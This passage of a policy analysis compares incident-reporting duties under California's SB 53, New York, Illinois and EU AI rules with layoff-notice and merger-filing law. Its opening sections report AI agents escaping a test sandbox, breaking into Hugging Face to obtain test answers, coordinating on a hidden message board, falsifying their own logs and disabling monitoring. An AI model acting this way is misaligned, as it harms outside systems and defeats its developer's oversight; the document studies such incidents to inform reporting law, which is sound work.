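The definition faced a public test in July 2026, the law's seventh month. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, including one it had not yet released. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability, with the usual safety filters switched off, in a test environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The models escaped, concluded that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its models.

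The public therefore first heard of the incident from the victim. Notice laws normally rely on the firm knowing first, but here the company that was attacked understood what OpenAI's models had done before OpenAI did. OpenAI told the public within a week, and a spokesperson said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board and 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also falsified parts of their own activity logs. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess whether the company had responded adequately.

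Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, had already told an Assembly committee hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

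Nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of incident, so whether the state was right depends on the fourth. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted that the incident met all the conditions for that kind. They wrote in July, when outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The secret messages and falsified logs reported in August make deception much easier to argue.

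The exclusion for tests is also narrower than KQED suggested when it said the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and Arnold and Llerena consider it arguably outside the exclusion.

The remaining condition is that the deception show materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with little damage falls far short of mass casualties. But there is a reasonable case that it was met, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The state's answer was defensible on 10 August and looks weaker given the later report. Either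 way, a condition this vague gives the developer a plausible reason not to report.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong, though he expected to do more work on it. He later told Mission Local that his broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. In September he and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws called the agents' behavior a "warning shot" and asked the leading companies to slow development together until safety research catches up, according to his office's *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*.

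OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it argued that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to better secure the development process. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026) includes an outside expert's view that such rules could hold back competitors with less money. Monitoring would help a developer notice an incident sooner. But unless lawmakers also changed the definition of an incident, a developer in OpenAI's position could still conclude that it had nothing to report.

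Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and had subpoenaed OpenAI by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued, arguing mainly that OpenAI's development practices are a public nuisance and that its promises about safety were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

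Neither argument depends on whether OpenAI owed the state an incident report. Bonta is using general law to pursue an incident that, by the state's own account, its AI law didn't require anyone to report. He also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Caraco lost on much the same point because it had received warnings before the seizure. The irregular activity OpenAI noticed in May could similarly count against it, depending on what the company understood at the time.

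### The same facts under other laws

New York's and Illinois's laws were not in force in July. They wouldn't have settled the question anyway, since both copy California's definition. Their shorter deadlines apply only once an event meets that definition.

New York's legislature originally chose a broader trigger. The RAISE Act as first signed required reports of incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm", according to the National Law Review. Its examples included a frontier model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. The July break-in would probably have qualified, although lawyers could have argued about how much evidence of increased risk it gave. That text never took effect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the governor had threatened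 to veto it or replace all of it with California's law, and that the compromise replaced much of it. Uniform definitions make compliance cheaper, but New York gave up the better trigger to get them.

The EU's definition has lower harm thresholds than California's. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one of the following:

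- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also names cyberattacks and calls for a first report within five days. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, and OpenAI did inform the AI Office.

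They also warn that future incidents may not be reportable. One reason for concern is that the act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. One of the models involved in July was unreleased. If a future break-in involved only unreleased models, the developer could argue that it owed no report, even though its unreleased models are likely to be its most capable.

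| Law | Does the trigger require harm? | Would the July break-in be reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, except for some deception | No, according to the state; arguable after the August findings |
| New York as first signed (never took effect) | No, evidence of increased risk was enough | Probably |
| New York as amended, and Illinois (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California |
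| EU, AI Act | Yes, but lower thresholds | Yes, according to Bastians and Herbosch; doubtful if all the models were unreleased |

The EU definition also has problems. DLA Piper notes that the act leaves many of its terms undefined or vague, and that companies have criticised this. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the question of how to judge seriousness uniformly, since reporting starts only once somebody has decided that an incident is serious. For high-risk AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty, the act reduces the problem by accepting an incomplete first report, as Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. With WARN's short notices, the firm similarly reports early with what it knows, and the argument about details comes later.

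### Near misses and the cost of reporting them

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines. If a reporting duty were triggered only by harm, the United flight would not count as an incident.

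The accident helped persuade the Federal Aviation Administration to set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days generally avoid a penalty for it. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, most of them about events in which nobody was hurt.

WARN and HSR cover planned events, so we can't learn the drawbacks of a broad trigger from them. US medical device rules are a better guide. They require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if they happened again. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report, starting when any employee learns of information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. The FDA makes the judgement about malfunctions somewhat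 easier by presuming that a type of malfunction that has already killed or seriously injured someone could do so again, until two years have passed without another such case.

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) covers about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. About 14,000 concerned deaths, 1.6 million injuries and 2.9 million malfunctions. A rule that required reports only for deaths and injuries would have removed 65% of the reports, including every warning that came from a malfunction alone.

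The FDA receives about 110,000 malfunction reports a month. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each, the agency would need about 115 people doing nothing else. Manufacturers met the 30-day deadline for 71% of the reports and missed it for about 14%, and the rest had missing or unusable dates. Three manufacturers sent more than half of the late reports.

These figures cover only submitted reports. In 1986 GAO estimated that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and it found that hospitals were less likely to report the more serious problems. Hospitals had no federal duty to report at the time, so the estimate mainly shows how little a regulator can learn from voluntary reports.

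The FDA has tried to reduce the number of reports by letting manufacturers summarise many similar malfunctions in one. This can hide a pattern from everyone outside the agency. Kaiser Health News found in 2019 that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 through one such programme, whose reports were not in the public database. In 2016 the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the data.

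A broad AI trigger could create the same flood, because the few companies that train frontier models run enormous numbers of agents. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If developers had to report every attempt, officials could receive thousands of trivial reports from a single test. Counting related events as one incident, as WARN's aggregation rule does for layoffs, would help a lot. The attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents would then require only one report.

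The device rule's test is whether an event could cause serious harm if it happened again. It would have covered the July break-in, since the same behavior directed at a hospital's systems could injure patients. But the test is harder to apply to AI. Thousands of identical devices can fail in the same way, so a manufacturer can estimate the effects of a second failure fairly well. An AI developer would have to guess which company the agents might attack next and what damage they might do, and it could easily guess low.

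A trigger based on what engineers can see in their logs would leave less room for guessing. A law could list a few events that a developer must report even if nobody is hurt:

- someone without permission obtains a model's weights
- a model gets into an outside system that it had no permission to enter
- a model disables or falsifies the monitoring of its own activity, other than in a test of that behavior

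The July break-in meets the second condition, and the falsified logs probably meet the third. The list would also cover two cases involving OpenAI's agents. Mission Local reports that they hijacked a German website in May, and Boone describes OpenAI's disclosure in October that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The list would not cover a model that manipulates people without touching any outside system, so lawmakers would still need a general category such as the one New York dropped.

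California already uses a trigger like this for stolen personal data. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California*, a company must notify residents when an unauthorised person has obtained their unencrypted personal information, or when the company reasonably believes so, and the law sets no minimum level of harm. The company must also tell the state if it notifies more than 500 residents. If the agents had taken the personal data of 501 Californians from Hugging Face, the company would probably have had to report the theft to the state. OpenAI, whose models took the data, would still have had no duty to report it under SB 53.

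Data-breach law also shows how much depends on when the notice period starts. In a case on FindLaw, the education software company Illuminate noticed suspicious activity on 8 January 2022 and confirmed on 24 March that someone had gained access to databases that might hold student information. It wrote to a student's guardians on 10 June, 153 days after noticing the activity and 78 days after confirming the access. California then required notice "without unreasonable delay", which let companies argue about what was reasonable. Since January 2026 they have had 30 days from discovery, as Daily Journal's *California data breach law tightens with 30-day deadline* explains. The fixed deadline leaves less to argue about, but a company can still dispute the date of discovery.

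SB 53's 15-day reporting period also starts at discovery, so a developer that doesn't investigate an odd log entry may never trigger the deadline. New York and Illinois improve on this by starting the period when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and the device rule goes further by counting what any employee knows. WARN's test is the strongest, because courts consider what the employer should have foreseen as well as what it knew.

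Reporting near misses also exposes a company to legal risk. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosures and research, and another developer could conclude that it would have been safer to publish less. Pilots get protection from penalties in exchange for their reports. The EU offers weaker protection. Its reporting template states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Full immunity would be a mistake for serious incidents, since it could protect a developer that had ignored warnings for months. For events where nobody was hurt, a rule against using the report itself as evidence seems worth its drawbacks, provided that officials can still use whatever they find independently.

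Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a little information about a wide range of incidents and more detail about serious ones. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and let an agency adjust the definition of an incident as it learns which events matter. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no general power to change the law's definition, so only the legislature can add near misses to the list.

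## What the form asks and whether firms answer truthfully

A firm that accepts it owes a notice still controls most of what the notice contains. In March 2025, for example, New York's Department of Labor added a checkbox to the state's layoff notices for employers to mark if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it must then name the technology. By early 2026, about 160 employers had filed some 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none had ticked the box. The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) still reported no ticked boxes in May, when more than 160 companies had filed. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, repeated the first-year result in December. Employers gave other reasons, such as economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy or the sale of the business.

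None of the 160 employers ticked the box. If 2% of employers were willing to tick it, the chance of that result would be 0.98^160, or about 4%, so the willing share is probably below 2%. The question also covers automation of every kind, including a warehouse that installs sorting machines, so it is harder to believe that none of the 160 had reason to tick the box than it would be if the question covered only AI.

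### Why nobody ticked the box

AI may not have caused these layoffs, and many surely had nothing to do with it, but employers elsewhere do blame AI in public. Giella reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which tracks the reasons given for job cuts across the United States, attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. That was 21% of the total, up from 54,694 cuts at the same point in 2025. If even 5% of the New York workers had lost their jobs to AI or automation, that would be about 1,400 people. The Challenger figures may be too high, though, because telling investors that AI is replacing staff sounds better than admitting that sales fell.

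Layoffs also often have more than one cause. A bank might close a department to cut costs after buying software that does half its work. The word "contributed" should cover that case, but the National Law Review points out that employers may not know whether the state means a contributing cause or the only one. It adds that they may not know what counts as automation, or whether they have to answer at all, because New York added the question without amending its layoff law.

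Some employers may understand the question but leave the box blank to avoid headlines, since New York publishes its notices. They also have little reason to fear being caught, because a blank box looks the same whether or not it is truthful. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations:

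- If an employer credited AI for the cuts in a call with investors but left the box blank, the absence of AI can't be the explanation.
- If an employer advertises the same jobs again within a year, automation probably wasn't the reason for cutting them.
- The department could ask a random half of employers what percentage of the lost jobs involved work that software now does. More positive answers would suggest that the checkbox had confused people.
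- It could keep some employers' answers confidential, to see whether publicity was the obstacle.
- It could ask a random tenth of employers for the planning documents behind the layoff and compare them with the form.

Until someone does this, confusion and the lack of any consequence seem a more likely explanation than widespread lying, since an employer that can read the question narrowly doesn't need to lie.

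California will allow a comparison with New York. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 951 on 30 September 2026, and according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, it requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, but leaves the thresholds, the 60-day period and the penalties unchanged. After it takes effect in July 2027, large employers that lay people off in both states will face a similar question in each, although in New York the question is only on the form, not in a statute. If the same companies disclose AI in California and not in New York, the legal duty made the difference. Connecticut has also required employers since October 2026 to say in their layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI.

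### Bills that would ask for more

The New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Workforce Impact Transparency Act* (2026), a bill introduced in January, would write the question into the layoff law to get better answers from employers. They would have to state whether the job losses resulted "in whole or in part" from AI or automation that replaced or materially altered the work of the people affected, which covers layoffs with mixed causes. Employers would also estimate the percentage of positions affected and describe the technology, but only "to the extent known", so a company could avoid giving a percentage by not calculating one. The bill would also set up a two-year pilot to evaluate whether employers comply and whether their data are accurate.

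A second bill, which both houses passed in June 2026, would separate the question from layoffs by requiring businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Its sponsors were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it in late August (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). An annual report could include jobs that a company stops filling, which never lead to a layoff notice.

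The "automation displacement protection act", which the National Law Review describes, would go furthest. Employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state would have to give notice before AI or other automation eliminated jobs, list the tasks to be automated and name the system's supplier. Affected workers would get 90 days of continued work or equivalent pay, or a place in a retraining programme. These protections could be valuable, but they would make it expensive for employers to answer truthfully. A company that attributed the same layoffs to weak demand would owe none of this, so the state would need some way to check the stated cause.

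Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. Under the bill, companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which doesn't currently receive ordinary layoff notices, and the results would be compiled in a public report. The information would still depend on each company's own account of why it cut jobs.

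### The merger form and the firm's own papers

The merger form relies much less on what a company chooses to tell the government. Each side must provide basic facts about the deal and hand over certain existing documents. The U.S. Department of Justice's complaint in *United States v. KKR & Co. Inc* (2025), discussed below, explains the rules. Item 4(c) requires all studies, surveys, analyses and reports prepared by or for officers or directors to evaluate the deal with respect to competition, competitors, market shares or possible sales growth. Item 4(d) adds the sales brochures given to possible buyers, similar analyses by bankers and other advisers, and any study of the savings expected from combining the firms.

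These papers are useful because staff wrote them for the firm's decision makers rather than for the antitrust agencies. An investment committee about to spend $300 million wants to know who the competitors are and whether prices can go up. Staff who misled the committee to please the agencies would be risking the firm's money. Limiting the duty to papers for officers and directors also leaves out most of the emails and drafts a deal generates, which keeps the volume manageable.

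A firm that leaves a required document out of its merger filing must give its reasons, and an officer, director or general partner must certify, under penalty of perjury, that the filing is true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge. An incomplete filing doesn't start the waiting period, so a firm that closes a deal after leaving out a required document may be breaking the law for as long as the document is missing. New York has no similar rules for its checkbox.

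### What KKR left out

In January 2025 the Justice Department sued KKR, one of the largest private equity firms, alleging that it violated the merger notice law in at least 16 deals during 2021 and 2022. According to the complaint, KKR altered documents in eight deals, omitted required documents in ten, and failed to file before closing in two, with some deals counted more than once.

Such omissions can hide evidence that a merger would reduce competition. When KKR bought Emsi, a provider of labor market data, it already owned Burning Glass, a leading competitor. According to the complaint, KKR filed two documents and left out 28, some of which described a "two-player market" and discussed possible price increases after the merger. A KKR partner marked the "Competitive Behavior" part of a chart for revision "for HSR purposes", and a subordinate deleted the whole row. The investment committee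 had already seen the original chart. After the deal closed, a consultant recommended raising prices by about 20% on average, partly because there was less competition, and the combined company adopted a strategy of increasing prices.

The omissions came to light because some filings contained suspiciously few documents. In March 2022 KKR filed for a $300 million purchase of TalentNeuron, the main competitor of the company it had formed from Emsi and Burning Glass. The department pointed out that this filing also contained only two documents. When KKR refiled a month later, it added a report that the investment committee had seen on the day of the original filing, just before a committee member certified that filing as complete. A subpoena produced three more documents, and KKR abandoned the deal. An experienced official will find it odd when a large purchase has almost no written analysis,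 but not when a layoff notice has a blank checkbox.

KKR agreed in August 2026 to pay $250 million. The government had sought more than $650 million. Cooley's *DOJ Announces 'Historic' $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026) reports KKR's position that it had acted in good faith and "consistent with industry practice". If KKR is right about industry practice, the agencies have been judging other firms' mergers on incomplete files too. KKR also said that outside law firms would reimburse the whole penalty.

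A federal judge approved the parties' initial agreement on 28 August (Medina, Whittaker and Lang, 2026, *Private equity firm KKR to pay $250M for alleged HSR Act violations*). The settlement becomes final only when the court enters a judgment, after a 60-day public comment period that ran into November, and KKR then has 30 days to pay. The settlement would also end any government claims over the firm's other merger filings from before the lawsuit. KKR faces a similar accusation in Europe, where the EU's antitrust enforcer alleges that it may have given incorrect or misleading information about a $23.7 billion acquisition (Law360, *EU Says PE Firm KKR May Have Misled Merger Review*).

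The case also shows how a firm can get around the form without making a false statement. Cooley warns clients never to alter documents, but adds that "not creating 'hot' documents in the first instance is the best approach", and suggests that antitrust lawyers review drafts before they reach officers or directors. A firm that follows this advice can certify a complete set of carefully worded documents. Firms can follow it only so far, because executives still need some honest analysis to decide what a company is worth.

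### The longer form and the court that struck it down

While the KKR case was pending, a longer merger form that the FTC had adopted in 2024 took effect on 10 February 2025. It required more documents, and the merging companies now had to describe in writing where their businesses overlap and what supply relationships they have with each other. It also covered certain defense contracts and foreign subsidies.

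BenefitsPRO's *Federal court ruling vacates FTC's expanded merger filing* (2026) reports that the FTC estimated the average filing would take 105 hours on the expanded form, up from 37. The American Action Forum's *District Court Strikes Down FTC's HSR Rule* puts the estimated extra cost at $139.3 million. The agencies reviewed a little over 3,000 filings in the year or so that the form was in use, so the extra cost comes to about $46,000 per filing. For a deal at the $133.9 million threshold, a filing from each side would add only about 0.07% to the price, but most of the total would be spent on harmless deals. If the agencies investigate about one reported merger in ten, as they did in 2020, around $125 million of the $139.3 million would be spent on deals they never investigate.

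The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and in *Chamber of Commerce v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), a federal court in Texas struck down the new form on 12 February. The merger law allows the FTC to require information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal may break antitrust law. Judge Jeremy Kernodle ruled that the agency hadn't shown that the benefits would "reasonably outweigh" the costs. According to the National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026), the FTC's inability to name an unlawful merger it had missed because of the old form counted against it.

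The FTC says a form almost 50 years old is insufficient for reviewing modern mergers. In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the antitrust agencies say the longer form is meant to help them find harmful mergers more efficiently and decide sooner whether a second request is needed. If it worked, some companies with harmless deals would spend more hours on the form but avoid months of further questions. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center that opposed the change, argued that many of the new requirements lacked strong evidence and amounted to "a regressive tax on mergers" because the paperwork weighs more heavily on smaller deals.

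Neither side has good data on the main question. The FTC asked the public for examples of harmful deals that had escaped closer review under the old form, which is roughly the evidence that the judge found missing. It could also compare how many second requests harmless deals received before the change and during the year of the longer form, though a new administration took office only weeks before the form took effect, which could also have affected the numbers. The KKR case doesn't settle the question, because the old form already required the papers that KKR is accused of withholding. The case is much stronger evidence for checking answers more carefully than for asking more questions.

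The old form is back in use, though companies may still file on the longer one. The FTC appealed, and in March an appeals court refused to reinstate the longer form during the appeal. In May the court paused the appeal until 31 December 2026 so that the agencies could write a replacement, which they expected to propose by the end of the year (Gibson Dunn, *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule*, 2026). A&O Shearman expects a final version in early to mid-2028 (*The HSR rollercoaster*). For the new form, the agencies have asked which requirements call for information that companies don't normally compile when evaluating a deal. The answers would help separate the work of copying existing papers from the work of writing new ones. The agencies also asked how much time AI tools save in preparing filings, so the 105 hours may already be out of date.

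### What an AI developer has to write

SB 53 leans towards the kind of answer that the developer composes for the state. A report of a critical safety incident must cover four things, and existing records could support each of them:

| What SB 53 requires in an incident report | Kind of answer | Existing record that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | Fact | System logs, including the first alert |
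| Reasons why it qualifies as a critical safety incident | Free text, partly a legal argument | The internal assessment of severity |
| A "short and plain statement" of what happened | Free text | The engineers' own review of the incident |
| Whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model | Yes or no | Records of where the model was running |

The act doesn't require any of the records in the last column to accompany the report, or a named executive to certify it under penalty of perjury. It does forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But a short account that omits an awkward detail would often be hard to call false.

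The Hugging Face break-in shows how much a short statement could miss. OpenAI disclosed its models' role within days, but the hidden message board and the number of agents involved became public only in late August. An honest short statement written in July might have included neither fact. Even an honest developer can report only what it has understood so far, but its records may contain evidence that someone else will notice.

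Unlike merger papers, AI records can be falsified by the system that produces them. The agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs without any employee trying to deceive the state. A law that relies on logs would have to require developers to store a copy where the model can't change it. The complaint against KKR suggests another safeguard, since the government could prove alterations by comparing the filed papers with the versions that the committee had seen. Developers could similarly register a digital fingerprint of each log when it is created, which would reveal later changes without revealing the contents.

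A complete log of hundreds of agents working for several weeks could be far longer than any office could read, and it might contain customers' data or instructions for an attack. An AI reporting form could narrow its request as the merger form does, by limiting whose papers count. A developer could attach the incident review and risk assessment that its senior managers received, along with a list of the other records it holds. It would have to preserve those records and hand them over if officials asked, much as merging companies answer a second request.

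The same approach would suit model releases. Large developers already have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in a public transparency report. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted information for five years. The company still chooses what the summary includes. If the state also received the assessment that managers used to approve the release, officials could check whether the public version left out a failed test.

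The cost argument that defeated the longer merger form is weaker for AI incident reports. If all frontier developers together reported 20 incidents a year and spent 105 hours on each, the total would be 2,100 hours, or about one person's working year, spread over some of the richest companies in the world. Time is a bigger constraint than money, because New York and Illinois will require a first report within 72 hours. Requiring only a short statement by that deadline, with the documents due a few weeks later, would let engineers work on stopping an incident before they collect documents about it.

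Developers could still do what Cooley advises merging companies to do and have lawyers soften every assessment before a manager sees it. That would do more damage in AI safety than in merger review, since engineers need frank internal reports to fix problems. Logs and automatic test results are less vulnerable to this because computers generate them in the ordinary course of work, and a developer that stopped keeping them would make its product harder to improve. A law could therefore demand logs and raw test results more freely, and internal opinions only after serious incidents.

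Tick-boxes would still be useful because officials can count them more easily than free text. A developer could answer yes or no to specific questions, such as whether a model had entered an outside system without permission or whether anyone had found altered logs. New York's experience suggests that such questions need clear definitions and an explicit legal duty to answer. If an executive also had to sign the answers and officials checked a sample against the underlying records, a developer that falsely answered "no" would face a risk that New York's employers don't face when they leave the box blank.

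## Enforcement: who can act, what silence costs and how it is found out

WARN is a federal law, but no federal official can enforce it. When an employer closes a plant without the required notice, the workers, their union or the local government have to sue. A merging company that skips its HSR filing faces two federal agencies and a penalty that grows every day. The AI laws fall between the two. Public officials enforce them, but the American fines are so small that a large developer could treat them as a minor expense.

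### What silence costs an employer

Suppose an employer wants to dismiss 200 workers who each earn $200 a day. A 60-day notice period contains about 42 working days, so paying everyone through it costs 200 × $200 × 42, or $1.68 million. If the employer dismisses them without notice and later loses in court, it owes back pay for the same 42 days, also $1.68 million, plus benefits such as medical bills that the company's health plan would have covered.

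The penalty is therefore about equal to the cost of obeying the law, so silence is cheaper on average whenever the employer might escape paying. If the chance of having to pay the $1.68 million is 10%, silence costs $168,000 on average and saves about $1.5 million. To remove that saving, the law would have to set back pay at ten times the wages.

The penalty is larger in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. GAO reported in 2003 that the federal appeals court for those states counted all 60 calendar days, while every other appeals court that had ruled counted only working days. If all calendar days count, the 200 workers would get $2.4 million, and silence would still be cheaper for the employer unless the chance of paying was above 70%. The fine of $500 a day to the local government adds at most $30,000. The employer can avoid the fine by paying the workers everything it owes them within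 three weeks of the layoff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

This calculation makes silence look more attractive than it usually is, because it counts all the wages paid during the notice period as a loss. If the workers' output covers half their wages, notice costs only $840,000, and silence saves money only if the chance of paying is below 50%. An employer that decided three months ago to close would have paid those wages anyway, so notice costs it little more than the paperwork. In Morra's survey of employers that had given notice, 61% said that preparing it cost less than $500, though 29% said productivity fell afterwards. When GAO interviewed 23 such employers a decade later, 17 said that some workers had resigned early, but only two called this a hardship, and two had experienced sabotage.

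The sum also omits damage to the employer's reputation and legal fees, which can include the workers' fees if the employer loses. But it leaves out factors that make silence cheaper, too. A judge can reduce the award if the employer acted in good faith, and in a Michigan case on GAO's list the judge reduced it to zero, although an appeals court had found a violation. Workers with less than 120 days' service may also be entitled to less than the full amount.

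The calculation best fits a firm that decides suddenly, has no work for its staff and won't be hiring again. Such a firm also has little reputation to protect and may have no money by the time anyone sues.

### Who sues and what they collect

Morra knew of only 66 lawsuits by December 1992, almost four years after WARN took effect. Workers hesitated to pay for a lawyer, and lawyers hesitated to take cases because they knew too little about the layoff to judge the claim. Local officials feared that suing would make their town look hostile to business. Morra suggested that Congress consider giving the Department of Labor the power to enforce the law. Congress never gave it that power, though New York's labor commissioner can enforce the state's own version of the law.

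WARN Act lawsuits have become more common. John Philo, a lawyer who represents laid-off workers, estimated in EC&M's *Fair Warning* that workers bring more than 100 a year. Bloomberg Law's *WARN Act Lawsuits Rise as Mass Layoffs Persist* (2023) found that complaints had been rising since early 2022, including four against Twitter. Bloomberg Government's *Layoff Surge Spurs Fresh Push to Update Federal, State WARN Acts* (2025) counted more than 200 federal suits citing WARN in the previous 12 months, although some mentioned it only in passing.

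These counts give a rough estimate of p. In 2001 there were 1,257 covered closings and layoffs for which BLS found no notice. If workers sued over 100 of them a year, the chance of a suit would be about 8%, and if they sued over 200, about 16%. The chance for an employer that broke the law is probably higher, since some employers in that count had probably done nothing wrong. But even if it is twice the higher estimate, about two out of three employers that break the law never face a suit.

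An employer that is sued may not have to pay. The Toledo Blade, an Ohio newspaper, analysed 226 federal WARN suits filed from 1989 to 2007. Judges threw out more than half, mostly because the employer said it had tried its best to give notice or couldn't have predicted its troubles, according to IRE's *WARN Act riddled with loopholes*, a summary by an association of investigative reporters. Nobody has a current success rate, and EC&M considers it almost impossible to work out, because the information is scattered across court files and many cases settle.

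Some workers do win large sums. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* describes a $20 million settlement with the company Bitwise, which also covered claims under California's layoff law, and a court award of millions of dollars in back pay against the Vermont Bread Company. The court refused to subtract from that award the value of help the employer had given workers after the layoffs.

Other workers find nobody left to pay them. National Machinery, which employed 549 people in Tiffin, Ohio, closed three days after Christmas in 2001 when its banks cut off its money. Many workers learned of it from the newspaper. The family that had sold the company three years earlier bought it back for $16 million through a new company, which took over the factory and customers but not the old company's debts. The new company hired nearly 240 full-time employees, many of them from the old one. Three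 former workers sued the old company and its majority owner, an investment firm, for at least $4,000 per worker. The investment firm argued that it was not the employer because it had owned the business without running it. Almost three years after the closing, the workers settled for $375 each before tax, about 9% of what they had asked for. The Toledo Blade's *Tiffin workers discover limits of WARN Act* (2007) quotes the judge who approved the settlement as saying, "That statute has proven to be no protection to you."

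Bankruptcy makes the result even harder to predict. In the rulings that GAO collected from 1998 to 2002, one appeals court held that a bankrupt company winding up its affairs no longer counted as an employer and owed no notice. Another court found that Jamesway, also bankrupt, had broken the law, but gave the workers' back pay no priority over its other debts, though it later gave priority to their legal fees. A Texas court ranked WARN claims with unpaid wages, which come ahead of many other debts. GAO also tried to contact 50 employers that had given notice in 2001, and found that by 2003, 18 had shut down or left no current contact details.

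Arbitration can stop a case before a judge considers it. Many employment contracts require workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator one by one. In the example above, one worker's claim is worth $8,400 plus benefits, too little to interest most lawyers, while a class action for all 200 workers is worth $1.68 million. In 2025, companies won 122 of 189 rulings (65%) on requests to send class actions of all kinds to arbitration, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2026). The rate for WARN suits alone could differ.

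### Raising the price

Lawmakers who want more employers to give notice can raise the chance that a violator has to pay or the amount it owes. The Fair Warning Act, a Democratic bill in the US House, mainly raises the amount. According to Bloomberg Government, it would lengthen notice to 90 days, add damages of 30 days' pay per worker to the back pay, and make parent companies' affiliates liable, which might have helped the workers in Tiffin. Ninety calendar days contain about 64 working days, so an employer that gave no notice would risk owing 94 days' pay per worker to save 64. Giving no notice would still cost less on average unless the chance of having to pay was above 68%. The bill had no Republican cosponsors in December 2025.

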